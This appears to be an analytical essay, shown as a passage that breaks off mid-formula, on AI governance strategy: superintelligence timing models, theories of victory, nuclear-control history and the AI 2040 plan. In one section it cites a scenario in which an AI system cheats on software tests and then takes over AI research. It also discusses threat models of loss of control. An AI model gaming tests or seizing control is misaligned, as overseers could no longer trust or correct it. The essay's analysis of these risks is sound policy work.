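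**Population** covers the creation of new beings, especially digital minds. People might mistreat these minds without realising it, because they are unfamiliar, may have no face or voice, and may suffer from things that wouldn't harm a human. They could also be very cheap to create in huge numbers. These risks call for *mind crime prevention*, which means avoiding computations that mistreat sentient minds. Fast copying also calls for *population policy*. Without limits, average income could fall towards subsistence, and a group of voters could win elections by copying itself. A democracy would have to deny some digital persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new voters, or let voting power go to whoever pays for the most copies.

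**Process** concerns how people make decisions. The situation would be new, technical and full of deep philosophical questions, so decision-makers would especially need *first-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding*. Because events could move faster than treaties, they would also need either *speed and decisiveness* or a way to slow AI down until ordinary decision-making can keep up. Rules need *adaptability* because familiar principles might stop working. For example, if an AI system could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, a person's consent would no longer show that a deal was fair, unless perhaps the person had an AI adviser of their own.

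Much of the material on allocation and process would apply to any technological revolution, which makes it easier to believe but less informative about AI. A harder problem is that the list doesn't weight its items. Rapid global decisions may disturb continuity, for instance, and two people who accept every item can still disagree about which to prioritize when they conflict. Bostrom and colleagues leave the design of concrete policies to later work. They add that proposals would probably have to be tailored to particular actors, who have preferences the list doesn't cover.

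### A shared shift without a shared direction

Even on a single issue, people who agree about f can be on opposite sides. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, A thinks the right amount of redistribution is 2 and B thinks it is 8. The circumstances of superintelligence add 1 to each, so both move up, as the method predicts, and A now wants 3 while B wants 9.

Suppose the current level of redistribution is 5. A used to want to cut it by 3 and now wants to cut it by 2. B used to want to raise it by 3 and now wants to raise it by 4. A campaigner could convince them both that superintelligence strengthens the case for redistribution, and A would still vote against every increase.

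This happens because the vector field compares each person's ideal in the new circumstances with the same person's ideal today, while the directional test compares an intervention with the baseline, which may be far from everyone's ideal. If p is the actual level of policy, a person wants an increase only when f_Y(X) is greater than p. Everyone wants an increase only when p is below the lowest ideal, and everyone wants a cut only when p is above the highest. In the example, people used to disagree about the direction when p was between 2 and 8, and they now disagree when it is between 3 and 9. As a result, everyone now wants an increase when p is between 2 and 3, but they no longer all want a cut when it is between 8 and 9.

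This is a serious problem if the aim is to show that everyone should back a particular intervention. The method still gives some information about how a political compromise should move. If policy is the average of the two ideals, it rises from 5 to 6, and any other weighted average also rises by 1.

We can also compare how much an increase from 5 to 6 would affect each person, assuming that dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the policy and a person's ideal. Before the shift, the increase would have raised A's dissatisfaction from 9 to 16, a loss of 7, and lowered B's from 9 to 4, a gain of 5. After the shift, A would lose 5 and B would gain 7. A mediator who weighs them equally should therefore reject the increase before the shift and accept it afterwards. However, the mediator has to compare A's losses with B's gains, which brings back the kind of ethical judgement that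 Bostrom and colleagues wanted to avoid.

The size of the shift also matters. If the circumstances added more than 3 to A's ideal, it would pass 5, and A would start pushing up alongside B. Abundance might have this effect on someone who opposes redistribution mainly because of what it costs, but a funder who knows only the direction of the shift can't tell whether it will.

### Where people can still agree

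Some policies lie outside everyone's preferred range, and races tend to produce them. A developer that delays a product for safety tests may lose to one that doesn't, so each may take fewer precautions than any would choose if they could all act together. If two people's ideal levels of precaution are 3 and 9 but the race has driven the actual level down to 1, both want more. OpenAI's recent appeal for someone to slow a race in which it is a leading competitor fits this pattern. Epsilon-magnanimity works similarly, because giving nothing is too little for anyone who cares even slightly, but it doesn't persuade someone whose ideal is zero.

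People with different values can also agree on a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of winning 100 units of wealth from superintelligence, with the loser getting nothing, and each country's benefit is the square root of its wealth. Gambling gives each an expected benefit of 0.5 × √100 = 5. If they agree in advance to split the winnings, each gets a benefit of √50, or about 7.1. They don't need to share any view about equality to sign this agreement. Pareto improvements are related to MacAskill's societal primary goods, which are useful to a society whatever it later aims for.

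Once a country knows it will win, however, it will refuse the offer, because accepting brings a benefit of 7.1 and refusing brings 10. In early 2026 there was still some uncertainty about who would win, at least among companies. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thought it unclear which AI developer was ahead and estimated any lead at a few months.

If a change would make someone worse off, people can sometimes compensate them on another issue. Suppose A wants a longer pause in AI development and less redistribution, and cares three times as much about the pause. B wants a shorter pause and more redistribution, and cares three times as much about redistribution. If a deal raises both by one unit, A gains 3 on the pause and loses 1 on redistribution, while B gains 3 on redistribution and loses 1 on the pause. Each has a net gain of 2, so both should accept the deal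 even though each dislikes half of it.

The same can work between value systems within one person. Bostrom's "moral parliament" is a way of handling uncertainty about ethics by imagining delegates for competing moral theories who debate and bargain over what to do. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the parliament may favour epsilon-magnanimity, since in a very rich world the delegates for the dominant theories would give up almost nothing by satisfying many of the weaker ones.

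This argument is most convincing for values that compete only for resources. If one group thinks digital minds must have the vote and another thinks they must not, greater wealth doesn't remove the conflict. Bargains need enforcement, which gives people with very different values a reason to fund verification technology. Bargains also favour the people who negotiate them. The girl in Azerbaijan has nothing to trade, so her share depends on other people's sense of fairness.

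People may not need to discuss their values. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement" from constitutional law, in which people agree on what to do but still disagree about why. They recommend such agreements when a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent, and they cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement that such agreements made possible. They wanted to bring together people worried about present harms from AI, such as biased algorithms, and people worried about much more powerful future systems.

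Their evidence that unity helps researchers influence policy is suggestive. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s maintained broad agreement on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited those defences. Stix and Maas argue that nanotechnology researchers, who quarrelled in public in the early 2000s, missed a chance to shape policy. These are a few selected cases, and they differed in many other ways.

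An agreement of this kind can also be temporary. Suppose A's ideal policy is at 3, B's is at 9, and current policy is at 1. They can campaign together until policy reaches 3, when A will be satisfied but B will want to go six units further. A funder who expects the coalition to last should find out where its members want to stop.

### How fast AI should arrive

People's values can determine whether they want AI progress to go faster or slower. The desideratum of expeditious progress combines a wish for humanity to reach its potential eventually with a wish for benefits to arrive in time for people now alive. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the balance between these depends on an actor's values. A thirty-year delay matters little to someone who cares only about humanity's eventual potential, but a great deal to someone who hopes that AI will cure a dying parent.

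Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability x, it increases life expectancy as long as

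(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the medicine. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Waiting can still be better than launching at once, because safety research may reduce the risk. Let p₀ be the initial risk of catastrophe, r the continuous rate at which research reduces it, m₀ today's yearly death rate (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best wait is then

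t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years.

Someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival would instead weigh the danger of launching against the danger that some other catastrophe strikes first, as Binder (2021) does in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. They would wait until another year's delay would improve the chance of a safe launch by no more than it would reduce the chance of surviving until then. If the launch risk starts at the same 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and the background danger is 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 29 years, by which time the launch risk is just under 1%.

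These two people agree on every fact about AI, yet the first wants to wait eight months and the second 29 years. If AI would otherwise launch in five years, the first should try to speed it up and the second should try to slow it down. Binder found this worrying because actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk, presumably because such actors would respond by launching sooner.

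People who care only about those now alive can disagree just as sharply. Suppose the risk is 50% and research can't reduce it. Someone who values all future years equally expects 700 years from launching and 40 from never launching, so they launch at once. Someone who discounts future years at 3% a year gets the equivalent of 16.3 years from launching and 18.2 from never launching, so they refuse. If they also think that life after superintelligence would be twice as good, the value of launching rises to 32.6 years and they launch.

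Bostrom also points out that the best date differs between groups. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and secure. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore tends to make the best date earlier. The best date moves later if one thinks that years beyond about seventy add little to a life, a view Bostrom rejects.

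The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He is guessing, but Bostrom has no evidence that they would accept a much higher risk. Haggstrom's strongest complaint is that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

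In a footnote to his paper, Bostrom allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would pass the simple test, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. That launch would be unacceptable on most moral views, which is another reason for doubt.

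One critic in the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. This resembles the condition that a recommendation must remain acceptable when everyone follows it, applied to generations instead of countries. Another critic found the paper's moral outlook impoverished. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse that outlook all things considered, but that it may be one caucus in a moral parliament. He had originally planned to analyse the best timing for reducing existential risk too, but left that for future work. His dates therefore reflect only one of the moral views that such a parliament would weigh.

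The factions may still agree about part of the timetable. Bostrom expects safety research to be unusually productive just after developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can then study the system itself. For many combinations of risk and progress, his models favour a pause of some months or a few years at that point. Someone who worries mainly about extinction would usually want a longer one. Both would then object to skipping the pause, even if they disagree about how quickly to reach that stage. However, they agree only on a well-run pause, and Bostrom lists many ways a real one could backfire, such as moving the work into secret military programmes or becoming permanent.

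A change in circumstances could bring their views closer together. If people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, without superintelligence, they could wait 50 years for a safer launch and face a lower risk of death than they would from waiting ten years today. Research on ageing might therefore win support for caution from people who now have the most reason to hurry. It would have less effect on those who discount the future steeply, since they would be impatient even if they expected to live for centuries.

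## Describing the target world: theories of victory

Coalition partners who push policy in the same direction must eventually ask where each of them wants to stop. To answer, they have to start describing a target world. People in AI governance call such a description, together with a plausible account of how to get there, a theory of victory.

The term "theory of victory" comes from military planning. War colleges teach officers to line up ends (the outcome they want), ways (the courses of action open to them) and means (the tools). Brad Roberts (2020), a defence analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, complains in *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue* that planners can list all three without explaining why these actions should produce that outcome. A theory of victory is that explanation. In war, it has to include how one side's acts will change what the other side chooses to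 do. Planners can write it down, test it in war games and invite outsiders to criticise it.

The word "victory" has long been controversial. In 1979 the strategist Colin Gray argued that the United States had no concept of how a nuclear war should end, and so had no basis for choosing its nuclear forces or deciding how to use them. Critics replied that nobody wins such a war. Roberts defends the word for conflicts that the adversaries see as zero-sum, but accepts that "theory of success" suits some broader kinds of national strategy. By that standard, "theory of victory" is an awkward fit for AI, since the United States and China would both lose from a catastrophe.

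Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, applied the idea to AI in *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock. They divide a theory of victory into an endgame and a strategy. The endgame is existential security, meaning that existential risk from AI stays negligible, either indefinitely or long enough for humanity to plan its future carefully. The endgame must also keep humanity's options open, because people might be unable to leave a safe but mediocre future once they had settled into it.

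The strategy must be plausible, which rules out persuading every major AI company to stop at once. It must also tell people what to do, which rules out hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier. The whole theory should also be robust, meaning it works in every plausible scenario, whether powerful AI arrives soon or late and whether making it safe is easy or hard.

Robustness is the hardest of these criteria to meet. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin et al., 2024) found that the best strategy changes with the scenario. It favours cooperative development if there is plenty of time and alignment is fairly easy. Seeking a strategic advantage looks better if time is shorter or alignment is moderately hard, especially when cooperation is unlikely. If alignment is very hard, a global moratorium may become necessary. Convergence Analysis accepts that a robust theory will probably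 be a set of if-then rules. But a funder has to choose a grant before knowing which condition holds, and different rules may recommend opposite grants.

### How small a negligible risk has to be

If the risk of an existential catastrophe is p every year, the chance of at least one within n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To keep the total risk below 1% for 1,000 years, the yearly risk has to be about 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

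Convergence Analysis gives an expected time to failure of several hundreds or thousands of years as an example of a looser standard. If the annual risk of failure, p, is constant, the expected time to failure is 1/p years, so 1,000 years corresponds to a risk of 0.1% a year. This adds up to nearly 10% over a century and 63% over the thousand years, which few people would call negligible. Keeping the total risk over a thousand years to 1% requires an expected time to failure of about 100,000 years.

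A falling risk is much more tolerable than a constant one. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years, the total never exceeds about 14%, however long humanity lasts. A temporary arrangement can also run a higher annual risk than a permanent one, provided that something safer follows. Fifty years at 0.02% a year adds up to only about 1%.

Nobody can measure a yearly risk of one in 100,000 for an institution that has never existed. The formula is therefore more useful for ruling out arrangements than for certifying that one is safe.

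### Three candidates

Convergence Analysis discusses three theories of victory without choosing between them.

**A moratorium** would use international coordination to prevent AI development beyond some threshold. If it held, it would provide security almost by definition, and humanity could still benefit from weaker systems and lift the ban later. Its supporters have to assume that governments will accept tight control of advanced chips and that none will decide it needs powerful AI before an adversary gets it. The version that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Time* makes no exceptions for militaries and requires governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

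A moratorium could fail suddenly if one country breaks out of it, or slowly as better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given system needs. Inspectors who start by watching large data centres might eventually have to watch ordinary computers. A ban meant to last decades needs a plan for this, but one meant only to allow ten years of safety research may not.

**An AI leviathan** is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, with the power to enforce security on everyone else. The first country or company to build transformative AI might impose it, or several might create it together. This would solve the moratorium's enforcement problem, but only if the builders could control the system and be trusted with it. A mistake in its design might be permanent. The economist Samuel Hammond proposes a "bounded" leviathan that humans could still overrule, but whoever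 can overrule it could misuse that power to weaken enforcement.

The choice between a leviathan and an ordinary moratorium should depend on each one's chance of success and how bad its failure would be. Convergence Analysis instead compares the chance that the first leviathan AI would pursue harmful goals with the chance that a moratorium would succeed, and says the leviathan isn't worth attempting if harmful goals are more likely. Suppose these chances are 30% and 10%. By this rule, the leviathan isn't worth attempting, even though it would have a 70% chance of success if nothing else could go wrong.

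Much else could go wrong, particularly if a country races to build the leviathan first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing also show why a race is so dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put their survival first, a rival that is falling behind has a strong motive for conflict. The paper also argues that a race makes loss of control more likely and undermines liberal democracy.

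**Defensive acceleration**, a term from the Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin, means developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, so that defence stays permanently ahead. Governments could pay for research on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI safety, and ban some offensive technologies. This requires less central control than the other two candidates. But private companies have no particular reason to develop protective technologies first, and people often can't tell in advance whether a technology will mainly help attackers or defenders. If slowing the offensive side requires a treaty, this approach faces the same problems as a moratorium. Convergence Analysis suggests that defensive acceleration may work better as a complement to another theory than alone.

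### Four scenarios for governments

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) focuses more on what governments might do and compares four scenarios. Barnett and Scher work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction the default result of building superintelligence soon.

They favour a halt, meaning a global moratorium that lasts until researchers have good reason to think progress is safe, possibly for decades. Because a halt lacks political support, they first want an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let governments halt AI development if they chose to. In a US national project, the American government races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI development worldwide. Under a light-touch approach, private companies continue developing AI with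 little interference. Under a threat of sabotage, great powers keep AI development slow by threatening to disrupt one another's projects.

| Scenario | What it depends on | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Broad agreement, and the ability to monitor and restrict AI | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | A lasting lead, aligned AI and restrained leaders | High | Low | High | High |
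| Light touch | Companies managing the risks with few controls | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Governments seeing and disrupting rival projects in time | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, and anyone who expects alignment to be easy would lower several of them. They list "difficult to implement" as a separate drawback of the halt, so its low ratings seem to describe a halt that works rather than an attempt that might collapse. They also concede that the halt is not a complete strategy, because someone would still have to decide how to resume development, perhaps through a single international project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN.

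Light touch has the weakest claim of the four to be a theory of victory. Barnett and Scher have seen no credible account of how it could stay stable, because they expect governments to step in as AI becomes militarily important. They also doubt that defensive acceleration could rescue it, since biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against.

### What people gain from a target

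The main practical argument for choosing a target world is that it exposes conflicts between interventions that all sound good. Delaney and colleagues judged cybersecurity desirable under almost all their strategic visions. For the threat of sabotage to work, however, developers' security must be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see each project's progress and disrupt it. A funder who pays for security that no state can penetrate therefore undermines a colleague who is trying to make mutual sabotage stable. Each grant looks like an improvement when judged only by the danger it addresses, so the two funders may not notice the conflict until they describe the worlds they are aiming for.

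Convergence Analysis thinks such clashes are a wider problem, because organisations may be pursuing incompatible theories without having stated them. Publishing a theory lets allies find out whether they are working towards compatible outcomes. Planning for one secure state may also be easier than countering each threat separately, just as new chess players often find it easier to learn one sound arrangement of their pieces than to memorise every opening trap. In *On the Need for a Blue Theory of Victory*, published in War on the Rocks, Roberts similarly warns that the United States and its allies have many powerful tools but no coherent ideas about how to use them together.

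Existential security keeps humanity safe and its options open, but it doesn't describe a good society. The field of "AI ideal governance", which Allan Dafoe identified in a 2018 research agenda, goes further by studying what institutions and norms should govern AI in future. One possible question is what a private laboratory truly committed to safety would write into its constitution.

The answers can affect present policy. If people want AI to take over dull tasks and leave them with fulfilling jobs, developers should build systems that work alongside humans. If people would prefer not to work at all, a universal basic income becomes more important. Even if full automation proves impossible, learning that people find it attractive would be a reason to share leisure more evenly.

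Critics usually object that blueprints for society are dangerous. The philosopher Karl Popper thought utopianism led to violence, and Robert Nozick doubted that any one kind of life could be best for people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the Buddha. Defenders reply that an ideal can cover institutions without prescribing how anyone lives, and that people can revise it. When the writer Holden Karnofsky polled people on several imaginary utopias, one built around personal freedom did much better than the less liberal ones. The poll shows that freedom appeals to people as a goal, but we can't learn from it which institutions would protect freedom after superintelligence.

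### Long chains, false confidence and other people's defeats

A theory of victory usually needs many things to go right. Barnett and Scher list seven challenges for a US national project: keeping the lead, keeping advanced AI from terrorists, avoiding war, overcoming technical limits, avoiding misaligned AI, turning better AI into a decisive advantage, and preventing a power grab at home. If the project has an independent 80% chance of meeting each challenge, its chance of meeting all seven is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. At 90% each, it is still only about 48%.

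This kind of calculation can mislead because the conditions are not independent. A large lead might leave more time for safety work while also making war more likely. Critics can also make any plan look hopeless by dividing it into more steps. The comparison is fairest between plans described in equal detail, and a halt has its own chain of conditions, from winning political support to restarting development safely. A route's conditions still apply to someone who avoids describing it, but that person may find it easier to change course when one fails.

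People can also become too confident in a plan because it is detailed. Each added step makes the plan easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described. Roberts quotes the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who held that no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first contact with the enemy's main force. Roberts responds that planners should build bargaining and surprise into the theory. That is easier for military planners, who have centuries of wars to study. Barnett and Scher still want more detailed plans for AI that might work, and AI 2040 is an attempt to write one.

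Even allies may disagree about whether an outcome is a victory or a defeat. In the Korean War, the United States aimed to restore the situation that existed before the North's invasion, while South Korea's leaders wanted to reunify the peninsula. An American success would have left South Korea's main aim unmet. Opposing sides can also both claim victory from the same result. Bartholomees, a military historian at the US Army War College, notes that Saddam Hussein suffered a huge battlefield loss in the 1991 Gulf War but could claim a strategic win because his regime survived.

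The complete success of a US national project would look like defeat to the Chinese government, and a permanent moratorium would look like defeat to someone who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing. This makes a plan less plausible as well as less fair, because people who expect to lose under it have reason to obstruct it. Keeping options open helps, but a country that has given up its AI programme may not believe its options are still open.

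### The nuclear proposals of the 1940s

Convergence Analysis uses nuclear weapons as its test case because people proposed recognisable theories of victory for them within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima. The philosopher Bertrand Russell began *The Atomic Bomb* (1945) three days after the bombing. His endgame was an international authority that alone could make atomic bombs, controlled all uranium, and had armed forces to protect both. His strategy was for the United States to use its temporary monopoly to insist on disarmament nearly everywhere else. He thought one or two brief wars might be necessary.

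Scholars disagree about how warlike Russell's position was in these years. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell proposed a conditional threat meant to prevent war, and Perkins (1994) also distinguishes such threats from a plain call to attack. But a strategy that relies on a threat must also cover what happens if the other side refuses. Albert Einstein considered that case and thought that even the easiest victory would require a ground invasion, leave Western Europe in ruins and force the victors to police the Soviet Union for generations. He preferred to reach world government by agreement and hoped the Soviet bloc would eventually join.

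The United States did propose an international authority, though without Russell's threat of war. According to the Department of Energy's official history, *Negotiating International Control*, a panel guided by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer recommended giving the authority a worldwide monopoly over most of the important work on atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no country could veto, and presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed banning the weapons first and discussing enforcement afterwards. The plan had failed by early 1947 because the Americans would not give up their bombs before controls were in place and the Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto.

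Soviet leaders may never have wanted an agreement. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that in August 1945 Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In November 1946 he approved adding international inspection to the Soviet proposals, after the Americans criticised them for lacking it. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

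The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The UN commission dissolved in 1952, as Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) recounts, and a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957 with partial measures against the spread of weapons. Deterrence replaced international control. Convergence Analysis doesn't count deterrence as existential security, because it relies on governments continuing to behave rationally. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that doesn't show the risk is negligible, because even a risk of 1% a year would leave a 44% chance of getting through the 81 years to 2026 without a catastrophe.

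The Baruch Plan described its end state in some detail but lacked Roberts's causal explanation, a reason for Stalin to accept inspection and give up his bomb while the Americans still had theirs. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against describing an endgame without a credible strategy than against having a target. It also gives some support to modest steps, since the partial measures of 1957 came into being and the world authority did not.

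Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think the Baruch Plan failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own, including mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. They still find some encouragement for people with ambitious targets, because a proposal that would normally have sounded naive became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. They also find that policymakers mostly muddled through, guided by short-term aims and poor information. They warn that this is a single case and a poor match for AI, because private companies lead AI development, AI would be harder to inspect, and it already has great economic value.

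### Whether plans survive competition

Alex Amadori's *The Three Filters* (2026) tests theories of victory against the incentives of the people who would carry them out. It argues that almost every plan for surviving superintelligence fails to prevent at least one of three outcomes: all-out war between nuclear powers, misaligned AI that kills everyone, or a permanent dictatorship. Amadori works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for international limits on superintelligence, but he presents the essay as his personal view.

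He begins by arguing that if whoever first controls a superintelligence can dominate everyone else, no government can safely let a rival get there first. The same pressure leads each developer to take one more shortcut, and companies will make AI only as safe as customers need it to be. For example, an engineer will accept a system that sometimes cheats on software tests as long as the engineer usually catches the cheating, and a system that is only that safe may then take over AI research.

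On this account, technical safety research is not a complete plan because it deals with only one of the three outcomes. Helping a responsible company to win fails because a government will seize its project before it finishes, or a rival will steal it. Racing to establish national control fails on all three counts because it provokes war, rewards carelessness about safety, and gives institutions absolute power, which no country has made its institutions strong enough to restrain. Amadori says he would fight anyone's plan to use superintelligence to set up a supposedly good world ruler, because he doesn't trust them with it.

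The test is valuable because it checks whether a plan still works when other people respond to it, which a description of an endgame leaves out. But Amadori claims more than he shows. He is "very confident" that a superpower which expects to lose the race will commit open acts of war. Yet the United States held a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. Amadori could reply that superintelligence would be far more decisive than early atomic bombs, but the case should still lower his confidence. He also says that all alignment work advances AI capabilities, but his main example is the training method that made the first ChatGPT possible, and one example can't establish a claim about a whole field.

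Amadori's own answer is international coordination strong enough to slow or stop progress towards superintelligence, together with widespread public understanding of the danger. Coordination would remove the pressure to race, but that pressure also gives every country a reason to refuse an agreement or cheat on it. Amadori accepts that coordination is very difficult and says the essay describes how the alternatives fail rather than arguing for coordination. A funder he persuades would still need to know why the US and China should agree to a limit.

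## A complete plan with a stated target: AI 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the most detailed public attempt to explain why the American and Chinese governments would agree and what they should do afterwards. It is a recommendation, whereas the group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast. In the version of that forecast its writers thought most likely, everyone dies. According to *AI 2040*, the post that announced Plan A, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments, and the plan delays it to 2040.

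The plan is a year-by-year story with more than a dozen supplements on the details. In the story, the American government makes only good choices. Everybody else follows their own interests, even when that means trying to thwart the Americans.

### From a deal to superintelligence

By 2028, AI dominates the presidential election, and the candidates argue about how fast to go. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project and used to work at OpenAI, explained their options in an August interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Under Plan D, American companies race as fast as they can. Under Plan C, the United States uses a few months of its lead to work on safety. Under Plan B, it also slows China against its will, with measures ranging from strict export controls to military strikes. Plan S shuts down frontier development. Plan A is a deal under which both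 countries continue developing AI, but slowly and in full view of each other.

The new president chooses Plan A in 2029 and China accepts. Neither country trusts the other, so *Introducing Plan A* describes a deal designed to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or places that depend on those two countries. The two governments tell these firms to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. They also look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that are hard to hide because each uses a whole power station's output, and sales records lead to most of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. All these chips then go to licensed data centres that the other side can audit.

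Data centres that serve customers stay private, but limits on the connections between their chips make them very inefficient for training new models. Data centres that train models must publish their work, including their methods. Kokotajlo hopes this will help outside scientists spot dangerous techniques and help companies in other countries catch up, so that no single company or government ends up in control.

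After a short pause, the two countries set a limit on how capable AI systems may be and raise it together. Existing companies keep training and selling models below the limit. In about 2035, development halts near the level of the best human experts. Both countries keep these systems under guard while using them to study alignment, cure diseases and do most white-collar work. Around 2040, if the research has succeeded, governments give AI systems the final say over a few critical matters, such as whether anyone can launch nuclear weapons, and leave ordinary policy to humans. Superintelligence follows soon after.

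### Testing a policy by writing it out

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains why the group prefers a story to a list of recommendations. It says that anyone with a proposal should try to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone in the story could do better by acting differently.

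Asking this question reveals several kinds of weakness. A plan to "beat China" to human-level AI usually doesn't cover what happens after victory. The essayist Gwern asks whether a winner with a one-year lead would sabotage the Chinese projects, bomb them, sell them the technology, or simply enjoy the economic growth until China catches up. Retraining schemes assume that AI, like earlier machines, will leave people other jobs to move into. If AI can soon do those jobs too, the schemes have no next step. Legal liability for AI developers might prevent some reckless products, but it does little to help a company that suspects its best system is misaligned and has a Chinese rival two months behind.

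The method also exposed a gap in the group's own plan. The group wanted the United States and China to pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers, but realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and changed their real policy priorities to match. This is the clearest case for the method, because a list could have included both "agree to a pause" and "verify compliance" without anyone noticing that work on verification had to start years before the pause.

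A scenario also has drawbacks. It follows one path, so a reader can't easily tell which details the writer is sure of and which the plan depends on. Writing it can also make that path seem more likely than it is. Richard Ngo, who helped improve Plan A, complains that it is hard to tell which events are goals and which are there for realism, as Zvi (2026) reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The AI Futures Project treats a plausible scenario as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder must submit to be considered for a contract.

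A writer who controls every character will also miss some of the moves a real opponent would make. Kokotajlo therefore wants policymakers to go further and play war games, in which somebody's job is to break the plan. Such a test only helps if people are willing to act on the result. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, a Japanese officer playing the Americans ambushed and wrecked the Japanese fleet in a practice game. His commanders dismissed the result because they believed the real Americans didn't know the fleet was coming. The Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle in much the same way.

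Plan A seems to have a blind spot of this kind. Almost nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret this, because he now thinks serious domestic regulation would be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. He learned this from critics after publication. That supports his case for publishing detailed plans, but it also shows that he still needed outside criticism after a year of writing scenarios.

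### The risks of going too slowly

The specialists Muehlhauser consulted in 2021 disagreed about whether slower AI progress was good at all. Plan A treats slower progress as good up to a point. If AI advances too fast, people may lose control of it or society may break down. But Alexander lists several reasons a very slow pace is also dangerous.

The main concern is that agreements break down over time. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last of them expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If the United States and China spend fifty years doing very little with their agreement, it will probably collapse and leave them back where they started.

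Hidden chips are another reason. AI 2040 calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage if it concealed the 1.5% of chips that inspectors fail to find and trained a military AI on them. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms keep improving, and once a university's equipment is enough to train a dangerous system, inspectors can no longer find everyone who might be training one. Delay also leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers that advanced AI could reduce, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

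These risks mean that the plan needs a target date as well as a direction. In the comments on Zvi's essay, a commenter defending the plan put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade by 2040 at about 50%. Spread evenly over the eleven years from 2029, that is a risk of about 6% a year. At that rate, the deal would have less than a 5% chance of lasting fifty years intact.

The other numbers here are invented. Suppose that building superintelligence at once carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, and that each year of research under the deal reduces the remaining risk by a tenth. If the deal breaks, a race begins, with the original 50% risk. Let p be the present risk of going ahead and h the yearly chance that the deal breaks. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as

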